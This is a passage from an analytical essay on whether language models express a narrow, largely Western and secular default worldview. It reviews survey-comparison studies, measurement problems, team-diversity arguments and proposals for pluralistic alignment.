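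- oversimplifying the context in which people will use the system
- imbalanced datasets
- inadequate metrics
- improvised testing
- individuals' lack of awareness of diversity
- homogeneous teams.

A checklist like this could be useful in a project review, but it isn't independent support for the earlier interviews. Both papers report 25 participants from the same projects, so they apparently rest largely on the same fieldwork, although the later one adds observations of internal messages and project documents. To find out whether homogeneous teams are a real warning sign, researchers would have to score many projects on all six signs and measure the bias in the finished products.

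### The argument from standpoint theory

The philosophical case for diverse teams comes largely from standpoint theory, which Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed from the 1980s onwards. The theory holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society and, more controversially, that people with less power can understand some social arrangements better than people with more. For example, a domestic worker has to learn how her employers think to keep her job, while they can manage without knowing how she thinks. Harding argued that research becomes more objective when it starts from the lives of marginalised people, because researchers then have to examine assumptions they would otherwise share without noticing.

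Applied to AI, the argument is that developers' assumptions influence their choices of data, rules and tests. A team rarely discusses an assumption that all its members share. People whom the assumption fits badly are the most likely to notice it, so a team that includes them should catch more mistakes. The difference between male and female experts in Pew's survey is roughly what the theory predicts. The women are presumably better placed than the men to judge whether AI design reflects women's experience, though the difference doesn't prove that they are right.

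Critics can accept all this and still doubt that hiring by demographic group will change a model much, because demographics are a poor proxy for views. Two women who studied computer science at the same university may agree with each other, and with their male colleagues, on most of the questions people ask a chatbot. Pew's survey found that experts' views differed by workplace as well as gender. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of female experts. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The staff of an AI company with equal numbers of men and women could therefore still be unusually trusting of AI companies.

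Most defenders of standpoint theory hold that a standpoint comes from reflecting on one's experience, not just from belonging to a group, so the lack of a difference between male and female engineers in the 2020 experiment would not surprise them. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using gender or ethnicity as the hiring criterion. A company that wanted religious perspectives on grief, for example, would do better to look for people who know about religion and grief.

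Another objection is that developers may lack the power to correct the biases they notice. A developer may see that an assistant never mentions faith but be unable to change it, because someone else decides what counts as a good answer. Werder and colleagues therefore recommend equal status between groups within an organisation and clear routes to promotion. According to the LinkedIn figures, women made up 20% of people hired as head of AI in the United States in 2025, about as low as their share of technical hires, so recent hiring has done little to give them more say.

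Diversity can also shift the burden of dealing with bias onto the people whom bias harms. If a team has one Black engineer, colleagues may expect that person to check every product for racial bias on top of their ordinary work, and to speak for millions of people who disagree. Black annotators in one small study, for example, hardly agreed on which uses of a slur were derogatory. The engineer may also have to choose between repeating the same complaint and getting on with colleagues. Making bias part of everyone's job, as one of the texts for the 263 programmers did, would spread the work more fairly.

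These objections count against using a team's demographics to measure how broad its model's worldview is. They don't justify excluding anyone, and fair access to well-paid jobs is worthwhile whatever its effect on a model's answers. A team can also get some of the knowledge that standpoint theory values from outside. Werder and colleagues themselves recommend GenderMag, a method in which developers of any gender work through a product from the point of view of varied imaginary users.

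### An experiment on language model teams

Researchers could adapt the 2020 experiment to language models. They would recruit several hundred engineers and randomly assign them to teams of five whose members had either similar or mixed backgrounds. Each team would get the same budget and the same pretrained model to turn into a general assistant. Random assignment matters because companies that choose to hire diverse teams probably differ from others in many ways, including how much they already worry about bias.

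Half of the teams would receive a fixed set of training examples, and the other half would choose or write their own. All of them would set the rules for the assistant's behaviour and design the tests it must pass before release. Evaluators who didn't know which team had built which model would then measure three things:

- error rates for users of different dialects and from different countries
- default answers to questions of value, compared with surveys of a stated population
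- omissions, such as how often replies to grieving users mention faith.

If team members' backgrounds matter mainly through the choice of data, diverse and homogeneous teams should produce different models only when they choose the data themselves. If background also matters through the rules and tests a team writes, some difference should remain when the data is fixed. Researchers could also give every engineer a questionnaire about values beforehand. If the answers predicted a model's defaults better than the team's gender or nationality did, critics who call demographics a poor proxy for values would be right.

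Further groups of teams could test the other objections. Some mixed teams could give every member the power to delay release, to test whether members' standing makes a difference. Some teams of similar people could pay outsiders from the missing groups to review their drafts. If their models did as well as those of mixed teams, consultation might be an adequate substitute for hiring, at least in its effect on the model.

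The experiment would have to be large because it would compare teams, not individual engineers. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of team takes about 64 teams of each kind, or 640 engineers in total if each team has five. Each team's model would also need several training runs, since changing the random seed alone can move a model's survey scores by several points. With a small open model, paying the engineers would probably cost more than the computing.

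The results would be most convincing on how teams notice problems and choose tests. They would be less convincing on whether team members are in a position to object, because engineers on a short paid project can criticise a plan without worrying about their next promotion.

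## What view of the world current models express

Researchers can ask any model survey questions and compare its answers with people's, but a question that measures a person's values may measure something else in a model.

### Comparing a model's answers with a population's

Most survey questions offer an ordered scale, such as four options from "very important" to "not at all important". Researchers ask a model the same question many times, or ask it how likely each option is, and compare the spread of its answers with the spread of people's answers. A common measure of the difference is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other.

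Suppose a population splits 40/30/20/10 across the four options, and a model always picks the first. The model agrees with 40% of people. Another 30% are one step away from it, 20% are two steps away and 10% are three steps away, so the distance is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.0$$

The largest possible distance on this scale is 3, when everybody picks one end and the model picks the other. Dividing by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.67. For a whole survey, researchers average over the set of questions $Q$:

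$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{W(q)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

where $W(q)$ is the distance on question $q$ and $N_q$ is its number of options.

| Model's answers | Distance from the 40/30/20/10 population | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the second option | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Each option equally often | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A model that answers at random therefore scores higher than one that always gives the population's most common answer. The random model would also score 0.83 against a population with the opposite opinions, split 10/20/30/40, so a high similarity can mean that a model has no consistent view. On a measure based on averages, a model that always picks the second option would appear to match this population perfectly, because the population's average answer is 2, even though 70% of people choose something else.

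### The first comparisons

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) traces this similarity score to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). That study asked nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of US demographic groups. The models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

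Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) compared a model's answers with public opinion in different countries and found that they most resembled opinion in the United States and some other Western countries. Atari and colleagues found in *Which Humans?* (2023) that GPT's answers to standard psychological measures were closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations.

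Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which compares countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, obedience and traditional family norms) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality and participation). All five models fell in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

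*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists the methods used in these studies. Santurkar, Durmus and Tao each used a different measure of distance. Some took a model's answers from the probabilities it gave to each option, and others used its single most likely answer. Their agreement on a Western lean is therefore more convincing than any one of the results. But companies have long since replaced the models in these studies.

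### Ten models and 50,000 respondents

Comparing models with whole countries does not show whether the models resemble, for example, Swedes in general or just educated and well-off people, of whom Sweden has many. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tried to separate the two using the European Social Survey of 2023–24, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, gay rights and authority.

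The researchers put the same questions in English to ten models, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. The models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3 and V4, and three Mistral models. The researchers then scored how close each model's answers were to each person's, from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores within groups.

| Groups, with the closer one first | Average difference in similarity |
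|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The differences are modest. A gap of 0.09 amounts to slightly less than half a step on a five-point question, averaged over the survey. But most of the differences point the same way. The models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and to people who were less religious. They were closest to Scandinavians and Central Europeans and furthest from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Contrary to the expected pattern, people on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities did.

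The religious gaps may come mainly from a few questions. Wightman and colleagues point out that most of the models either refused to answer questions about gay people and gender equality or answered in favour of equal rights, which sets the models apart from people with traditional views. A survey with more questions on topics like income inequality might have produced smaller gaps.

The researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income and the other traits, to test whether these explained the differences between countries. The gaps between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. A Bulgarian therefore still tends to be further from the models than a Swede with similar education, income and religion.

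Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely individuals matched a model, about as much as all 15 personal traits together, or more. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%. More than half of the variation is therefore between people who live in the same country and share the same traits, and a national average shows none of it.

The result also depends on what counts as a value. The survey includes 21 short descriptions of a person, each standing for an abstract value such as security or independence, and respondents say how much the person is like them. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less on these questions than on the wider set, which may partly reflect each country's politics and media.

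### Close to Sweden, or unlike any country?

A model's views can be closer to Sweden's than to Bulgaria's without being very close to either. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 10 on homosexuality, which was higher than every national average.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They put 625 scenarios to 106 models, with 150,000 queries per model, and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as tradition, achievement and self-direction. They scored the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on the same values. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the gap came from differences in average values rather than in how much the answers varied.

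The models also clustered tightly together, which fits the complaint that they offer one narrow outlook. The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. The models responded to scenarios, while the people answered an interviewer's questions, so part of the gap may come from converting two kinds of answer to one scale. The description of the cluster is even less certain. According to the study, the large commercial models mostly resemble its rarest human type, people who value novelty, power and independence. But in the study's own table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are listed under another type, which combines an interest in power with almost no interest in novelty.

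In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) to estimate how a population's adults would answer ten World Values Survey questions, instead of giving their own opinions. The researchers then placed the estimates and the real answers from 40 countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. A guess at the exact centre of the map would have been closer, at an average of 0.40 units. The models' estimates for people in general were therefore off-centre, though these distances do not show in which direction.

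When the prompt named a country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models clearly contain a good deal of information about national values that doesn't show in their default answers. The remaining error was smallest for Iran and largest for Thailand, with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also among the worst five. Three of the four models, all except Gemini, also overestimated how far countries favour self-expression.

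The models' picture of the world was also out of date. When the prompt gave no year, their estimates on average best matched a survey that was 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the country's latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the change. In six others, including India, Indonesia and Japan, values had moved one way and then back, and the models reproduced this reversal reasonably well in only four of the 24 combinations of model and country.

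### How ChatGPT ranked places

Some judgements about countries cannot be compared with a survey. Between March and May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for an audit published in January 2026 as *The silicon gaze*. Each question compared two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The questions covered 311 qualities, from safety and bread to intelligence and smell. The places included countries, American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

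The researchers instructed the model to answer with only one name, telling it, "You have to pick one." They asked about each pair of places twice, once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. With 197 countries and territories, this took 38,612 questions for each quality.

In the ranking for "smarter" people, all high-income countries were in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad came last. France came first for both artistic people and bread, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low for both, despite having their own bread traditions. Kerche and Graham (2026) add in the university's announcement, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, that the neighbourhood rankings closely followed existing social and racial divides.

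Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the audit's forced choices and older models don't reflect how people use ChatGPT or how current models behave.

The first half of this reply has some merit, and Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the format suppresses nuance. A forced choice also hides how strong a preference is. A model that associates cleverness with Finland only slightly more than with Portugal could still choose Finland both times, producing the same ranking as an overwhelming preference would. The models the researchers tried also sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, so a country's exact rank means little.

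But the format may not explain the direction of the bias. When the researchers asked the ordinary ChatGPT website for the best country in the world, it declined to name one and listed countries under several criteria. All the countries were high-income, and most were Western. This was a single conversation, so a larger test with free answers would be worthwhile.

OpenAI is also right that the model is old. The researchers chose it because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4o, after finding that the two differed in only 3% of choices on one quality, friendliness to LGBTQ+ people. That is weak evidence that they agreed on the other 310 qualities, and even weaker evidence that the rankings apply to the models of late 2026.

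Kerche and colleagues argue that bias of this kind is intrinsic to generative AI, not a correctable anomaly, but an audit of one model can't establish that. Their results suggest that companies can change at least some of this bias. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, and the rate was highest for offensive qualities such as stupidity and ugliness. The researchers suspect that post-training caused this. If so, OpenAI could also train a model to decline to rank countries by intelligence, although that would hide the associations without necessarily removing them.

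### How far to trust survey answers

OpenAI's objection applies to most of the research in this field, because surveys also force a choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. One study that used two-option dilemmas also examined six answers that GPT-4 gave in its own words, and five favoured neither side. In such cases, the survey produces a stance that ordinary users would not see. Some researchers found that models answered fairly consistently in both formats, while others found that cultural differences grew when models could answer freely. The most worrying result comes from the STONIC benchmark, in which the correlation between a model's value profile on a questionnaire and in free text was typically only 0.04.

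Models' answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson reports that Google's LaMDA gave diverging answers in 2022 when questions about family used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". More recent small models are also sensitive to wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and varied the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, rewording the instructions or changing the symbols for the options affected the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. For many questions, such changes had more effect than telling the model to answer as a different person.

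Researchers' technical choices can change the conclusion too. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and compared their average answers with people's, using the squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. One Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from Americans when the software drew words at random, and 0.188 when it always picked the most likely word. Depending on this setting, the same model's answers could resemble a Western country's or differ more from Americans' answers than Iranians' do from Germans'.

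Even the good match was partly superficial, because the Mistral model had roughly the right average opinions but combined them in ways that real people don't. People's answers to different questions tend to be related. For example, those who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to want mothers of young children at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, and the model's pattern differed from Americans' far more than any two of the national populations differed from each other.

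A model may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Many questionnaires check for this by including reversed statements. A sociable person, for example, should agree with "I enjoy parties" and disagree with "I avoid parties". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this check to 56 models and attributed most of their apparent consistency to response habits rather than underlying traits. Didenko and colleagues cite figures for 56 models in which such habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in answers, compared with 9% to 16% among people.

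Models may also recognise what a question is testing. In an experiment described in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers rewrote 84 questions to make their purpose less obvious. Answers to a personality questionnaire became much less coherent in all eight models tested. The effect on a values questionnaire was weaker and appeared in only five of the eight, so this problem may affect values questionnaires less than personality ones.

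The few studies that have tested the link between models' stated values and their behaviour have found it weak. Didenko and colleagues cite one that found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task. Another found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between a model's values and its ratings of the corresponding actions.

*GYROval* itself offers a partial defence of such tests. Didenko and colleagues put 224 everyday dilemmas to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Russia's YandexGPT. They varied the topic and whether the model had to give advice, act, choose for someone or judge someone else's conduct. They also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. This suggests that such tests are more reliable for comparing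 how secular models' answers are than for measuring how secular any one model's answers are.

Stability doesn't guarantee that the test measures values, though. In 129 of the 141 dilemmas that the researchers could classify automatically, the second option was the one that raised a model's score, and the main test never swapped the order. A model that tended to choose the second option would score high under every condition and keep its rank. The test also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show which population a model resembles.

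### Which findings hold up

Several of these criticisms apply mainly to small models or to personality tests, and some researchers have found ways to avoid them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), cited by Daryani and colleagues, had models estimate the share of people who would choose each option. Rewording the prompt barely changed the estimates, with a correlation above 0.96 between the two sets. Daryani and colleagues used this method for their 40 countries, which makes their results more robust than most. But the method measures how a model expects people to answer, and a model can describe Nigerians' values accurately without reflecting them in its advice.

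The lean towards secular and egalitarian answers is probably real. A habit of agreeing can't easily explain it, because giving egalitarian answers to the European survey means agreeing that gay people should be free to live as they wish and disagreeing that one would be ashamed of a gay relative.

Tests that resemble ordinary use, such as those on religious content and everyday prompts, also point in this direction, and they avoid the problems of multiple-choice tests. But the models' advice on personal dilemmas was far too individualist to match Nigerians and slightly too collectivist to match the Japanese, so models that lean Western on some values may not do so on all of them.

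Studies using different surveys, measures and models also find that models are closer to rich Western countries than to others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested seven models on 64 countries and found the best matches with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Chile's place near the top suggests that "Western" is only a rough description.

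The more specific claims are much less certain. The data can't reliably show which one country a model most resembles, because changing the decoding method can change the answer. The differences by income and education in Europe are plausible and agree across most of the ten models, but they are small and come from one survey in one language. A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whose views it expresses. When Czolgowski and Iyasele compared small open models from the United States, Poland and China, none of them matched its home country best, and the Chinese model did worst of all on Chinese respondents.

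### Has the gap narrowed?

Newer models contain more information about other countries, but their defaults show little sign of having moved closer to the people they used to match badly. The five GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested spanned several generations, and all fell in the same part of the map. The European comparison includes three pairs of older and newer versions of more recent models. A smaller spread between countries means that a model matches them more equally.

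| Model | Average similarity to respondents | Spread between countries (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.0247 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.611 | 0.0234 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 |

The GPT and DeepSeek models hardly changed. Claude improved on both measures and had the highest similarity of all ten models, but Wightman and colleagues note that Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale. Because the middle is never very far from any answer, choosing it raises a model's average similarity and can shrink the differences between countries. Opus 4.7 also refused 21% of the time, up from 8.5% for Opus 4.6.

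Anthropic may regard this as progress, since its constitution asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. A model that declines to take sides imposes its views on fewer people. But an answer near the middle of a survey scale doesn't show what the model will assume when a user asks for advice about a marriage or a funeral and it has to say something. To find out whether that gap has narrowed, researchers would have to give successive versions of a model the same everyday requests and compare the replies with what people in different countries would want to hear.

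## Arguments for and against one narrow default

Someone can defend a model's one-sided answers by pointing out that every model has to lean some way. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a strong lean is acceptable, or that a particular model leans in the right direction. The defence runs together three claims:

- A model must have some default.
- The default may be narrow, which here means that the model answers from one outlook even where reasonable people disagree.
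- The default that today's models tend to have, which is fairly secular and egalitarian and closest to opinion in rich Western countries, is the right one.

Someone could agree that AI systems need some default and still want a broad one. A devout developer might be happy with a narrow default and object only that the current one is secular.

### Why some default is unavoidable

Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because building one requires some view of which language is worth including. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a moderate answer is itself a political position, that declining to answer favours whichever side is already stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models choose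 their words partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still be one-sided in a single conversation.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. If a model declines to choose between two evenly matched parties, for example, it is hard to see which of them benefits. The conclusion doesn't depend on that argument, though. When a user mentions a loss, the model has to leave faith out, bring it in, or ask whether the user is religious. Asking is probably the broadest option, but it is still a default, and some grieving people would find the question intrusive.

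The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't support a narrow default any more than a broad one. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they spend most of their paper comparing ways to get closer to perfect neutrality.

### The case for a narrow default

If a model gives everyone the same answer to a question, its developer can test that answer before release, a journalist can publish it, and critics can hold the company to it. A model that varies its answers by user is much harder to check, because a tester sees only some of the answers that users get. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) want models to represent more perspectives, but they accept that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

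Some values arguably shouldn't vary by region. Suppose most people in a region believed that a husband may beat his wife. A model that adopted local opinion would tell a beaten woman there that her husband had done nothing wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that developers may need to build in limits even against practices with wide local support. Otherwise, whoever governs a territory would acquire the right to decide how people use AI there. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, calling for a floor of non-negotiable objectives that takes priority over representing people's preferences. It concedes that this floor would exclude a great many preferences that people actually have.

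Adapting to each user also has dangers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that models already tend to mirror the assumptions in a prompt. A model that also learned from one person's reactions could make this worse, since people can react only to the answers they have seen. Across millions of users, the result might resemble the echo chambers that critics attribute to social media. The model would also have to know or guess who is asking. If it inferred from a name that a user was Muslim and changed its advice on marriage, it could be wrong about the user's religion, and even if it were right, the new advice might not be what that user wants.

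A developer may also openly serve a particular audience, as religious schools and party newspapers do. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for a British national model, nicknamed "ChatGB", and the far-right platform Gab's wish to train a "Christian LLM". The developer of such a model deceives nobody if it is clear about whom the model is for. A rule requiring every model to represent every outlook would forbid these projects and might leave users with many models that all offer the same balanced mixture.

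Simple arithmetic can favour a single answer as well. Suppose 70% of users would prefer the secular reply to a message about grief, 30% would prefer the religious one, and the model can't tell who is asking. If it always gives the secular reply, it suits 70% of them. If it gives the two replies in proportion to their popularity, the share it suits is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

For any majority between 50% and 100%, a model that always sides with the majority suits more people per reply, on average, than the proportional model does. But if the majority is 70%, its single answer fails the same 30% of people every time.

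### The case against it

Most people affected by a default had no part in choosing it. In a 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, mostly in the United States. They cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, for which five contractors supplied half of the feedback, and a 2022 Anthropic project in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. These figures are old, but the written specifications that now serve some of the same purpose come mostly from company staff. Ziems and colleagues still describe users as having relatively little influence over design.

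Gabriel argues that this would be a problem even if the developers' values were correct, because someone who had discovered the true moral theory still couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, which he regards as a possible form of domination. "Domination" seems too strong a word for a chatbot that a user can close, but it fits better when an employer, a school or a public office requires people to use the model to get something they need.

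A second complaint is that models don't disclose their default. When researchers asked WebGPT what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and especially American customs. A description of a Western wedding is fine if the model labels it as one. Users who take an assistant to be objective will find it harder to allow for its slant than readers of a newspaper they know is conservative. The problem can arise even when the answer is true. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

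*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises the habit of calling training on average preferences democratic, since averaging erases legitimate differences between groups. It also suggests that narrow defaults have a commercial appeal, because one coherent way of answering is easier to scale and to turn into a consistent product. This may well explain why narrow defaults are common, but it doesn't give users a reason to think they are good.

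The problems with a narrow default are more serious because more than a billion people now use AI. If 30% of a billion users would prefer a religious reply to a message about grief, 300 million people have to know to ask for one. A newspaper with the same slant would reach far fewer people and would have rivals with other slants. The contrast is weaker if rival AI models also differ in their slants.

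### Do rival models offer a real choice?

The best-known evidence that they don't is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4, such as requests for a slogan or for ideas. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported on 25 models in detail. They scored the similarity of two answers the way CLIP filters compare pictures with captions, with 1 as the highest possible score.

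- In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8.
- Answers from two different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. China's DeepSeek-V3 and America's GPT-4o scored 0.81.
- The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

Some answers were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

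Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgements of answers, 25 for each item. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Training with such a reward model could lead an assistant to arbitrarily favour one of several equally good answers. Part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect, however. When answers are nearly equal in quality, there is little variation to predict, so the correlation shrinks even if the reward model is no worse.

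*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Among answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so the excess is real but much smaller than it first appears.

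The 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, and from only one if each model had an entirely distinct way of answering. The count of eight models is closer to what we would expect if each model were entirely distinct.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them. They did confirm the concentration in the famous example by sorting the models' answers by content. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models and 80.5% of those from 15 mostly newer ones. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

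This is only indirect evidence about values, since two models can both describe time as a river and still give different answers about God. The study that scored 106 models on ten basic values is more relevant, and it found that their scores clustered tightly. But Gemini and Grok clearly differed in how they described political figures. Users can probably find a model with a different political slant, but those who want a less secular or less individualist adviser seem to have fewer options.

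### Gabriel's search for fair principles

Several proposals fall between a single narrow default and no shared default. The survey question on whether homosexuality is justifiable is a good test of them because countries disagree widely about it. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that question 10 out of 10.

Gabriel treats the choice of values as a political problem. He considers three ways that people who will keep disagreeing about morality could still choose principles for AI fairly.

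One option is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate, since thinkers have defended them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. They would only partly settle the survey question. Agreement is widest on protection from violence, so a model that followed them would refuse to help anyone persecute gay people. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't mention sexual orientation, and a right to be left alone is compatible with many views about what is moral. Gabriel acknowledges that, in general, rights that forbid harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to particular goods give more guidance but have less support.

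Another way to choose a default is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a gay teenager or a conservative imam would presumably reject a default that insulted either. They might prefer a model that explains what different people believe and treats the user with respect. This is only a guess, though, and a developer who runs the thought experiment alone could easily end up with their own opinions.

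The third way is to combine people's views by voting or public discussion. Voting has the advantage that people have actually endorsed the result, but Gabriel points out that it can run into paradoxes. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible defaults for the survey question:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | Present both sides | Decline to answer |
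| B | Present both sides | Decline to answer | Approve |
| C | Decline to answer | Approve | Present both sides |

Two-thirds of people prefer approving to presenting both sides, two-thirds prefer presenting both sides to declining, and two-thirds prefer declining to approving. Whichever default wins, a majority would prefer another. Voters would also have to decide who can vote, and the world's adults could easily choose a less liberal answer than a company's customers would.

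### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing a model to represent several reasonable viewpoints instead of one. Sorensen and colleagues define three versions.

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
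- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

An Overton-pluralistic model would answer the survey question by setting out the main religious and secular views and the reasons for them. A steerable model would answer as a Catholic or a humanist if the user asked it to. A distributional model would first need a population to match. If that population were the country with the lowest average, the model would usually answer 1.

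Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional models mainly for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey. They would be an odd default for advice, because a user who asked twice might get opposite answers and, as the grief example shows, they would suit fewer people than the majority's answer. Steerable models serve users who know what to ask for, so they still need a default for everybody else. That leaves Overton pluralism as the most plausible default of the three, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to answer like this. One drawback is length, since a grieving user probably doesn't want a survey of world religions. Another is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

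### Personalisation within limits

Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models adapt to individual users under three tiers of control. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change, the company adds its own rules, and users choose the rest. On the survey question, a user could choose a model that answers from a conservative Christian outlook or a progressive one, as long as it stayed within the law and the company's policy.

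The outermost tier is the weak point. In a country that bans the "promotion" of homosexuality, the law would impose a narrow answer on everyone, including gay users. Gabriel's warning about whoever happens to govern a territory applies here. The 2024 paper treats who should set the bounds as an open question. It also notes that adapting a model takes effort, and that minorities may have to do more of it because the default fits them worse. People who never change a setting would still get the company's default, so the choice of default would still matter, though less than it would without personalisation.

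### Approximating neutrality

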